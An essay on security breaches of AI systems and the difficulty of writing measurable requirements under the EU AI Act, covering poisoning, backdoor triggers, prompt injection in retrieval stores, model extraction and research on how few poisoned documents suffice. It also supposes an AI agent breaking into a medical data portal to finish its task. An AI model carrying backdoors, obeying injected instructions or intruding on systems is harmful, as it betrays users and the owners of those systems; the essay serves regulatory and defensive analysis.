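# The many forms of security breach in AI systems and the difficulty of writing measurable security requirements

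## What a measurable security requirement is and what the EU AI Act asks for

An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the data, software and interfaces through which people use it. Attackers can break into it in ordinary ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They can also exploit how the model learned, how it reacts to unusual inputs, and the traces that its training data leave in its answers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges the providers of certain AI systems to guard against both kinds of attack and to demonstrate, before a system goes on the market, that they have done so. This requires a way to measure security. Engineers have good measures for brakes and encryption, but to what extent anyone can measure the security of an AI system is an open question.

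### How a model comes about and where attackers get in

Take software that sorts job applications, one of the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Nobody writes down rules for a good application. The developer collects past applications and the decisions that recruiters made on them, and chooses a mathematical function f with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, usually written θ. Training software runs the function on one application after another, compares each output with the recruiter's decision, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction shrinks the error. For n examples, with x for an application and y for the decision on it, the aim is to make the average error

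(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where L is a penalty for a wrong answer. After many passes the developer freezes the parameters and puts the model into use: a new application x goes in and a score, f_θ(x), comes out. Practice is messier. Developers often start from a pre-trained component that another company made, and some systems go on learning after sale.

The notation helps distinguish what attackers can do. An attacker who alters the training examples or the pre-trained component changes θ, and with it the model's behaviour towards everybody. One who can only submit applications cannot change θ but can search for an x that gets the wrong score. One who can only read the scores may still be able to copy the model or infer that a particular person's application was among the training examples.

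Security engineers classify the damage by three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A security breach is a loss of any of these caused by someone exploiting a weakness. A leaked application is a loss of confidentiality, a planted preference for graduates of one college is a loss of integrity, and an attack that freezes the sorter on the day of the deadline is a loss of availability. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same division for machine learning (availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise) and adds misuse, in which someone deliberately gets around the restrictions a generative system's owner placed on its use.

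A system can only be called secure or insecure against a specified attacker. A threat model specifies that attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy also lists the type of system, predictive or generative, as a dimension. The capabilities in the NIST taxonomy include control over the training set, the model or the source code, as well as query access, which is the ability to submit inputs to the system and see its outputs.

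For the application sorter, one threat model might describe a rejected candidate who knows nothing about the model but can submit fifty versions of a CV to get one through. Another might describe a contractor who labels training data and can alter one record in a thousand unnoticed. The sorter could withstand every attempt by the candidate and still be compromised by the contractor within a week.

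### What makes a requirement measurable

A measurable requirement has a stated quantity, a method for measuring it and a value that counts as passing, called the acceptance criterion. "The lift shall be safe" has none of these, while "The cable shall carry ten times its rated load for an hour" lacks only a method for loading the cable. The test should also be repeatable, though engineers often leave this condition unstated. Two competent laboratories that apply the method to the same product should reach the same verdict. Otherwise, a manufacturer can choose a lenient tester.

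Encryption is one of the clearest examples of a measurable requirement. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a public algorithm that scrambles blocks of 128 bits with a secret key. For a given key K and block P there is exactly one correct output C. In a known-answer test, a laboratory takes a list of triples (K, P, C), feeds each key and block to the product and checks whether the output is C. The quantity measured is the number of mismatches, and the passing value is zero. Since the calculation involves no chance, every laboratory gets the same result. Much of this testing is now automated. NIST operates a server that gives each implementation a set of tests, typically several for every algorithm it supports. Vendors can also test their products against published answers, but NIST treats this as an informal check that does not replace validation through its own programme.

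Even here, the test does not measure security. In the AES standard, NIST accepts an implementation as compliant once an accredited laboratory has tested and validated it, but cautions that "cryptographic security depends on many factors besides the correct implementation" of an algorithm. Known answers test whether an implementation computes AES correctly. Concluding that it is secure also requires believing that AES itself resists attack, a belief that rests on a quarter of a century of public attempts to break it. With 128-bit keys there are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of key and block, so any list of known answers covers only a tiny fraction of them. The test works because accidental programming errors tend to spoil many outputs at once, but it would miss a fault that somebody planted to appear only under one secret key.

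Some properties of AI systems fit the same form reasonably well. A contract could require the application sorter to agree with a panel of recruiters on at least 95% of 10,000 applications that the developer has never seen. This requirement has a quantity, a method and a passing value. The test is also repeatable within a known margin. If the true rate of agreement is 95%, results on fresh random samples of that size will typically differ from it by √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

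But that calculation assumes that applications arrive at random, whereas attackers look for the input or training record on which the system does worst. The relevant measure for security is therefore the system's worst performance across everything the threat model permits, which a sample average estimates poorly.

### Conformity assessment and harmonised standards

These duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain products under those laws. The European Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as one example.

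Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets its legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most Annex III systems do this assessment themselves, a procedure called internal control. But providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that can stand in for them. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor with an official designation, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. AI in Annex I products goes through the procedure set by the relevant product law. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider of a self-learning system fixed in advance do not count as substantial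 modifications.

The provider of the application sorter therefore assesses its own system against the criteria. This makes their wording important, because wherever the criteria leave room for judgement, the provider is the first to judge.

Harmonised standards are meant to narrow that room. Recognised European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if its content matches the law, cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove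 compliance.

Providers can ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but few will want to. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. It is also just a legal status, so a system can have it and still be breached by an attack that the committee did not foresee.

### The wording of Article 15(5)

Article 15 is where the Act deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph is the one on attackers. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses in them to change how they are used, what they put out or how well they perform. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For weaknesses specific to AI, those solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures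 to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

- data poisoning, the manipulation of training data
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components that go into training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs that someone has designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

This paragraph specifies no quantity to measure, no method and no passing value, so "resilient" has no threshold. As a threat model, "unauthorised third parties" specifies the attacker's legal position but not their knowledge, access or budget. Even the duty to have the measures applies only "where appropriate". The list also mixes attacks with model flaws, which are weaknesses that an attacker might use.

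It would be unfair to blame all this on bad drafting, because one article has to cover both exam-marking software and surgical equipment, and EU product law usually sets goals in the statute and leaves the engineering to standards. Still, the Act treats its three subjects differently, and so does the Commission's later request to the standards bodies.

| | Article 15 of the AI Act | Standardisation request of June 2025 |
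|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Providers declare levels and metrics in the instructions for use; the Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods | Standards must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate metrics and levels |
| Robustness | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies; the Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods | Standards must cover all elements of Article 15(4) |
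| Cybersecurity | Systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties, by means appropriate to the circumstances and risks | Standards must cover all elements of Article 15(5) and take account of the Cyber Resilience Act |

Article 15(2), the paragraph on measurement, names accuracy and robustness and passes over cybersecurity. It goes on to mention "any other relevant performance metrics", and a determined lawyer could fit security in there. But paragraph 1 lists all three subjects and paragraph 2 only two of them, which is hard to put down to accident. (Where robustness stops and cybersecurity starts is itself unsettled enough that a legal study, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets out to match the Act's terms with those of machine learning.)

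### "Objectively verifiable criteria"

The demand for objectivity comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision replaced an earlier one from 2023 and asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. Its second annex requires the harmonised standards in all ten areas to include, "where applicable", procedures for verification, validation and testing, "objectively verifiable criteria", and implementable methods for assessing compliance. The later passage on cybersecurity consists of the two instructions in the table and adds nothing about measurement. The second instruction refers to the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements.

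On a natural reading, the phrase demands less than a measurable requirement in the sense above. The same annex permits specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based", and anyone can verify objectively whether a provider followed a process. The *Article 15* guidance from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, separates checks that have a yes-or-no answer from checks that need an assessment in context. An auditor can answer yes or no to whether evidence of cybersecurity testing exists, such as a penetration test or a vulnerability scan, but has to assess in context whether the protections are "strong and appropriate". The yes-or-no check can confirm that somebody tested the system and wrote up the result, but it doesn't measure how hard the system is to breach.

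A standard could thus satisfy the wording of the request without measuring resistance to attack. It is less clear that such a standard would satisfy the request's purpose. The request's preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based". According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its security goal, which seems to involve more than checking paperwork.

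The European Commission also defines the "state of the art" that the standards must reflect as what practitioners accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. This definition is sensible for most products. But new attacks on AI systems tend to appear first as research, so a standard can meet the legal definition and still not cover the attacks already in use.

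### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities among the main reasons. They did not change Article 15.

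Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under a recital to the amending regulation, one lawful sale before the date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Recitals are not strictly binding, but the Court of Justice has treated them as highly authoritative, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out. The exemption is awkward for security because a private company could sell its application sorter unchanged for years after 2027 without ever meeting Article 15, while attacks on such systems improved.

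The standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so no harmonised standard under the AI Act yet gives a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity. Under the Act, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils certain conditions there. But somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate protection under that statute against threats such as data poisoning.

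### The argument against a single objective test

A sceptic may argue that a duty as open as Article 15(5) can never be turned into criteria that anyone can verify. To state this objection precisely, we define a single objective test as one fixed procedure, the same for every system within its scope, whose verdict does not depend on who carries it out.

1. Security breaches of AI systems take kinds that differ in target, timing and harm.
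2. Results for different kinds cannot be put on one scale.
3. Even for one kind, a passed test speaks only for the attackers it simulated.
4. A conformity test must give a fixed, repeatable verdict across many systems.

Conclusion: no single objective test can establish the security of an AI system.

The premises about variety and the lack of a common scale count against a single score, but a standard could avoid both problems by requiring a system to pass every one of several separate tests. To object to that approach, the sceptic has to rely on the premise about simulated attackers, and how much that premise proves depends on what "establish" means. If it means ruling out every successful attack, then AES has never passed such a test either, and the conclusion is true but of little use to a regulator. If it means giving good grounds to rely on a system against a stated threat model, the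 conclusion would matter a great deal, but it needs much more evidence. The premise about fixed verdicts is partly a claim about law, and the legal demand is looser than the premise suggests because the request includes the qualifier "where applicable" and allows process-based specifications.

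## What counts as a security breach in an AI system

The sceptic starts from the premise that breaches of AI systems differ in target, timing and harm. This variety is also a practical problem for testers, because a test plan has to begin with a list of what could go wrong. Article 15(5) of the AI Act gives five categories. Other organisations have compiled their own lists, which divide attacks into kinds differently from the Act and from each other.

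### The Act's five categories

The application sorter could suffer any of the five. In data poisoning, a contractor who labels past applications might mark down every graduate of one college, and the model would learn to do the same to new candidates. In model poisoning, the supplier of a pre-trained component could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

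An adversarial example might be a CV with a few inconspicuous changes that move a weak candidate to the top of the ranking. In a confidentiality attack, a competitor might copy the CV sorter by querying it and recording the answers, which is one form of model extraction. Someone else might use membership inference to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which would reveal that the person had once applied for a job. Model flaws could make any of these attacks easier.

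| Category | What the attacker reaches | When | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data or its labels | Before or during training, including retraining | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
| Model poisoning | Parameters, architecture, training process or a pre-trained component | Usually before or during training | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
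| Adversarial examples, model evasion | Inputs | In use | Integrity |
| Confidentiality attacks | Outputs, or the stored model and data | Mostly in use | Confidentiality |
| Model flaws | Nothing new, since the weakness is already there | Arises in design or building; open to exploitation at any time | Any of the three |

The premise looks right, since a contractor with access to training labels and a candidate with a doctored CV have little in common. But the categories are less distinct than the table suggests, because the legislators used several criteria at once. They defined poisoning and adversarial examples by what the attacker tampers with, confidentiality attacks by what the victim loses, and model flaws by the source of the trouble. A single attack can therefore belong to two categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy,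 cites research in which poisoning the training data made it easier to infer sensitive facts about that data later, which makes the attack both data poisoning and a confidentiality attack.

Backdoors cause a similar problem. The attacker typically tampers with training and then, perhaps months later, supplies an input that contains the trigger. The draft European standard prEN 18282 defines model evasion as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. This definition, read literally, includes backdoors.

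The Act's list of attacks also doesn't clearly cover inputs that make a model use far more time or computing power than normal. Vassilev and colleagues class these energy-latency attacks as a threat to availability. A sorter that takes an hour to give the right score has made no mistake, so the input isn't an adversarial example in the Act's sense, and none of the other categories fits well either. This may not matter legally, because the general duty in Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's performance, and the list is not exhaustive, as Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. But a tester who checked only the five categories would probably miss these attacks.

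### How other lists count

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal, so one technique can appear in several categories. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input, either directly or inside a document the model processes, to divert it from its intended use. The taxonomy lists it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, while the Act's list does not mention it by name.

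The misuse category exists mainly for jailbreaks, in which a user gets a generative system to produce something its owner has tried to block. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the damage poorly because the service keeps running, the attack may not leak any secrets, and the system does what this user wants. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity than under robustness, which seems right because the user is deliberately defeating a protection.

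MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the American non-profit keeps up to date, instead groups attackers' techniques under 16 "tactics", the aims that an attacker pursues during an operation, from reconnaissance to impact. The techniques are steps in an attack, and many cause no loss by themselves, such as reading a company's conference papers to find out how its model works. One breach of the application sorter might involve ten ATLAS techniques, so the number of techniques doesn't show how many ways a system can fail.

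ATLAS also grows quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now has monthly releases, and that the phase of a continuing project with companies that ended with the April 2026 updates added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A European standard that copied the catalogue would be out of date before it was published. Still, MITRE rates the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which could help a tester with a limited budget. Copying a model through queries has the highest rating and membership inference the lowest. I would not take much comfort from that low rating, though, because the attack can consist of ordinary-looking queries that the victim never notices.

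OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, has published two relevant lists. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, the *AI Security and Privacy Guide*, as covering poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy leakage, along with recommended controls. This is close to the Act's division. The second, the *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, covers only software built on language models. Its entries include prompt injection and "insecure output handling", in which a program acts on a model's answer without checking it first (Huwyler, 2025, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*). The Act regulates whole systems, but its list barely covers weaknesses like this one, which are in the code around the model.

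Huwyler proposes a rival division into nine domains, three of which (biases, unreliable outputs and drift) can occur without an attacker. Model extraction appears in two domains, as an adversarial attack and as a threat to intellectual property. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents from 2025 into the domains, and every one fit, with 81 under misuse and 36 under unreliable outputs. This complete coverage is weak evidence for the taxonomy because its domains are so broad. Misuse includes deepfakes as well as prompt injection, so we can't tell from the figures how many incidents were breaches in the Act's sense.

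A few attacks show how differently the main lists count:

| Attack | AI Act | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that slow the system down | No category of its own | Availability breakdown | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting |
| Jailbreak | No category of its own | Misuse | LLM Jailbreak |
| Corrupted document in a search store | Probably an input that causes a mistake | Indirect prompt injection | Retrieval Content Crafting; RAG Poisoning |
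| Copying a model through queries | Confidentiality attack | Privacy compromise | Extract AI Model |
| Stealing the model file | Confidentiality attack, on a broad reading | Left to conventional cybersecurity | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |

### Attacks and accidents

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) of the Act, on robustness, as covering inadvertent errors and faults, and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate attempts to interfere. If a hospital's diagnostic model starts making mistakes because a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images from the ones the model was trained on, that is a robustness problem. If somebody alters the images to cause the same mistakes, it is a cybersecurity problem. Machine-learning researchers would use "robustness" for both and call the second kind adversarial, which is one reason lawyers and engineers misunderstand each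 other.

Drawing the line by intent has some odd results. Imagine that a tired contractor mislabels a hundred applications, and that a bribed contractor mislabels the same hundred in the same way. The resulting models could be identical, and so could the harm to applicants, but only the bribed contractor has carried out an attack. (Even then, one has to accept that a person with permission to label data can be an "unauthorised third party". The sensible answer is that permission to label does not include permission to corrupt, but the wording leaves room for argument.)

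The legal duties differ too. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer from this wording that the robustness duty is slightly stricter, and suggest that providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over the behaviour of outsiders. That plausibly justifies the general rule, but the rule would hold the provider to a higher standard for the tired contractor's labels than for the bribed contractor's.

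The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both accidental and deliberate events as cyber threats. The AI Act accepts certificates under that law as evidence of cybersecurity, to the extent that they cover the requirements of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict between the two laws' definitions.

The draft standard contains the same conflict. Its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems concerns "malicious third parties", but its definition of a cybersecurity incident includes any event that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability, with no reference to an attacker. Under the second definition, an employee who publishes the training data by mistake has caused a cybersecurity incident, although nobody has attacked anything. The drafters also borrow an ISO definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness". This works well for a database,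 but the application sorter is wrong about 5% of the time even when it is working normally, and those errors are hardly losses of integrity in the security sense.

The distinction between robustness and security mostly helps testers decide where to look: at likely conditions for robustness, and at the worst case for security. Testers may find the same weakness in both places. If a CV sorter fails on unusual spacing, an honest applicant could trigger the failure by accident and a dishonest one could exploit it, so it is both a robustness problem and a security problem.

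Some accidents create the opportunity for an attack. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages. This is an ordinary error until an attacker takes over such a name and waits for victims, a technique that MITRE lists. The AI Vulnerability Database, which Krawczyk and colleagues describe, separates security from performance but includes this kind of link. It places insufficient training data under security, as one of the weaknesses that let an attacker get around a model.

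### A corrupted document in a search store

Many systems built on language models look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. A recruiter might use such a system to ask about candidates' references. If a candidate slips a corrupted reference into the store, what kind of attack is that?

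Under the Act, data poisoning concerns the training data set, which never included the reference. But the draft standard's definition also covers data used "during inference or retrieval processes". The draft defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that the system later processes as input, and names retrieved information as one source. A reference with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate fits both of the draft's definitions. If the reference contains only a false claim about the candidate's experience, it fits only the data poisoning definition, because there is no instruction.

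Other lists differ on how to classify the poisoning of such stores. Vassilev and colleagues count it as indirect prompt injection, while MITRE treats planting the content as a separate technique, which an attacker may use with or without an injection.

Poisoned training data and corrupted reference documents are easier to tell apart by their mathematics than by their names. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters θ, and the damage can persist after someone deletes the data. A corrupted document in the search store leaves θ unchanged and enters the model as part of the input x, so deleting the document normally ends the attack. A tester generally has to train a model on poisoned data to study it, but can test the search store by planting a document and asking some questions.

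If one team tests for poisoning and another tests for prompt injection, each may leave the search store to the other. Testers can avoid this gap by listing every place where an outsider can write something the system will later read, and testing each one. The tests should include false statements as well as hidden instructions, because a filter that catches instructions may let false statements through.

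### Copying a model by theft or by questions

A competitor who wants the application sorter could break into a server and steal the model file, or could send the sorter thousands of CVs and train a new model on its answers. The draft standard calls both model theft and classes them as confidentiality attacks. This makes sense from the owner's point of view, since the competitor ends up with the model either way. But according to a note in the draft, confidentiality attacks exploit a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces, which doesn't fit stealing a file very well.

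The classification matters because the draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional security to other standards. Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by imagining the AI model replaced with something that makes no inferences, such as a set of rules written by an expert. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. Membership inference is clearly AI-specific by this test because handwritten rules have no training data to reveal, but file theft is not, because someone could steal the rules too.

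Copying a system by questioning it is harder to classify. If the sorter were a simple points system (two points for a degree, one for each year of experience), a patient competitor could still reconstruct it from its answers. The vulnerability would remain after the replacement, so the proposed test would classify it as conventional, even though the Act's list presents confidentiality attacks as AI-specific and machine-learning researchers have studied this one for years. The test would give a different result if copying a neural network and copying a points system were treated as different vulnerabilities, so its result depends on how narrowly one describes the vulnerability.

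However model theft is labelled, a tester needs two entries for it, one for the places where the model file is stored and one for the query interface. Ordinary penetration testing can cover the first. For the second, the tester has to measure how good a copy an attacker can make through queries and what resources that takes. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other, since even a model on a perfectly secured server has to answer its users. A provider who relied on the draft alone might also overlook the server, because the draft's definition of model theft includes theft from the server, but its scope leaves server protection to other standards.

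### Model flaws

"Model flaws" is the vaguest of the Act's five categories. Nolte and colleagues note that the term has no established counterpart in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is often a bug, but the attacks the Act lists generally work on models without bugs. An adversarial example exploits the way a properly functioning model responds to its inputs, and membership inference exploits traces that normal training leaves behind. Nolte and colleagues propose reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities, and they ask for a clearer definition in the standards.

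The draft standard does not yet define a model flaw consistently. It defines one as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system, but a note adds that model flaws "exist independently of external attacks". The note contradicts the definition, under which a weakness becomes a flaw only when someone exploits it, so there would be no flaw to find before the first attack.

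The note is surely closer to what the drafters meant. A few entries later, they define an operational vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited", and the same wording would fix the definition of a model flaw. But it would also make the category enormous. An ordinary image classifier that errs on some slightly altered pictures would have a model flaw if someone could exploit those errors. Most of its competitors would have one too, so a rule against all model flaws would forbid most models.

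It therefore seems best to treat a model flaw as a possible cause rather than a fifth kind of attack. The tester would inspect the design and configuration, record each weakness, and note which attacks it makes easier. For example, if the sorter reports its confidence to six decimal places, this might help an attacker with both copying the model and membership inference. The tester would record one weakness to fix and test both attacks. Counting the weakness as a separate breach would count the same problem three times.

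### An AI agent as the intruder

An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out actions, such as browsing the web or running programs. Suppose a company sends its agent to collect health statistics, and the agent breaks into a government's medical data portal to get them. People might well call this an AI security breach, but the system the agent breached is the portal.

An agent that breaks into a portal may not have been breached itself. The draft standard defines cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An agent can break into a portal without an outsider's involvement and with all its own defences intact, because of poor training or careless instructions from its developer. Its behaviour would then fall under Article 15(4), if the agent were a high-risk system and the behaviour counted as an error, or under the provider's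 wider risk management.

It would be different if someone had turned the agent against the portal by hiding instructions on a web page. Vassilev and colleagues describe such hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection. There would then be two breaches, first the agent's loss of integrity and then whatever the portal lost. MITRE's External Harms category also applies only when there is an attacker, in this case one who uses a system to cause damage outside it.

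The agent's provider therefore has to test both whether outsiders can take control of the agent and what it does when nobody interferes. An agent could resist every injection in a test and still break into a portal because that seemed a quick way to finish its task. The portal's operator has a simpler job, at least in theory. The operator has to include AI agents in the threat model as possible intruders and keep them out whether or not anybody sent them.

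## Poisoned data and poisoned models, and what can be measured about them

Data poisoning and model poisoning both leave a model with the wrong parameters θ. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates only the training data, and the developer's software then computes the wrong θ from it. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model itself or a pre-trained component of it, so θ can be wrong even if every training record is genuine.

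Usage of these terms varies, though. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses "model poisoning" for hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in a model's parameters during training, which includes much data poisoning. An assessor who has only the finished model usually can't tell data poisoning from model poisoning, but preventing the first requires checks on the data and preventing the second requires checks on the suppliers.

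### Lower performance and hidden triggers

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a share s was corrupted, and compared each with a clean twin of the same design. They measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

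Δ ≈ C · sᵃ

where C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. If the damage depended smoothly on the share of poison, a would normally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and in one regime of a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent is always below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage.

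An assessor can measure poor performance caused by poisoning without knowing anything about the attack. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends tests on held-out data for attacks that push performance below the required level. A small drop is harder to attribute to poisoning, since few assessors have an otherwise identical, unpoisoned model for comparison.

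A backdoor, by contrast, can leave ordinary performance intact. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a certain short phrase comes first, the model agrees with the user's wrong answer nearly every time. Its accuracy on questions without the phrase is about 88%, the same as before the backdoor was added.

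### What an assessor can measure

Researchers describe poisoning attacks with a handful of quantities, and most of them are available only to someone who already knows the attack.

| Quantity | What it takes to measure it | Possible without knowing the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Number or share of corrupted records | The training data and a way to recognise corrupted records | Only as a rough estimate |
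| Attack success rate: how often the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present | The trigger and a description of the behaviour | No |
| Clean accuracy: how often the model behaves correctly when the trigger is absent | Ordinary test inputs | Yes |
| Near-trigger accuracy: how often the model behaves correctly when it sees something similar to the trigger | The trigger, to construct the near misses | No |

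Clean accuracy is the easiest score to measure but the least informative about backdoors, because a competent attacker tries to keep it high. The other scores can mislead even someone who knows the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reports success mainly as the share of prompts on which a model misbehaves at least once in 32 attempts. If the chance of misbehavior on each attempt were 2%, that score would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Both figures would be correct, so a standard that set a maximum success rate would also have to specify the number of attempts.

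Ordinary benchmark scores sometimes hint at a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean twins on four common benchmarks. The average score stayed within roughly 2.5% of the twin's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, some models' scores differed from their twins' by up to 10%, though again the difference was visible only because there was a clean twin to compare with.

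### Why a few records can be enough

Training reduces the average error across all records, both clean and corrupted. Suppose a contractor marks down a few graduates of one college, while thousands of genuine records show recruiters inviting such graduates to interview. The two sets of records conflict, and the model will mostly learn the pattern in the genuine ones. Adding a trigger to the corrupted records removes the conflict, because genuine records almost never contain the trigger. A model with enough parameters can then fit both sets without changing its behaviour on ordinary applications.

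Adding clean data also weakens the effect of the poison less than it reduces the corrupted share of the data set, because a bigger data set means more training steps. If the software goes through the data once, each corrupted record shifts the parameters once, however many clean records surround it. Training on the clean records in between could still gradually undo the effect, so this rough argument needs testing.

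### Does a larger model need more poison?

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for AI) reported the largest test of data poisoning so far. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on far more text.

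Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

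The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with a final rise of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

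The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, although further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. It also appeared in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller data set. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the attack.

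Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that 250 documents might not be enough to make a leading model steal data.

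*SilentCall* (2026), a follow-up study, describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor in how it uses software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% success rate that counted as a working backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

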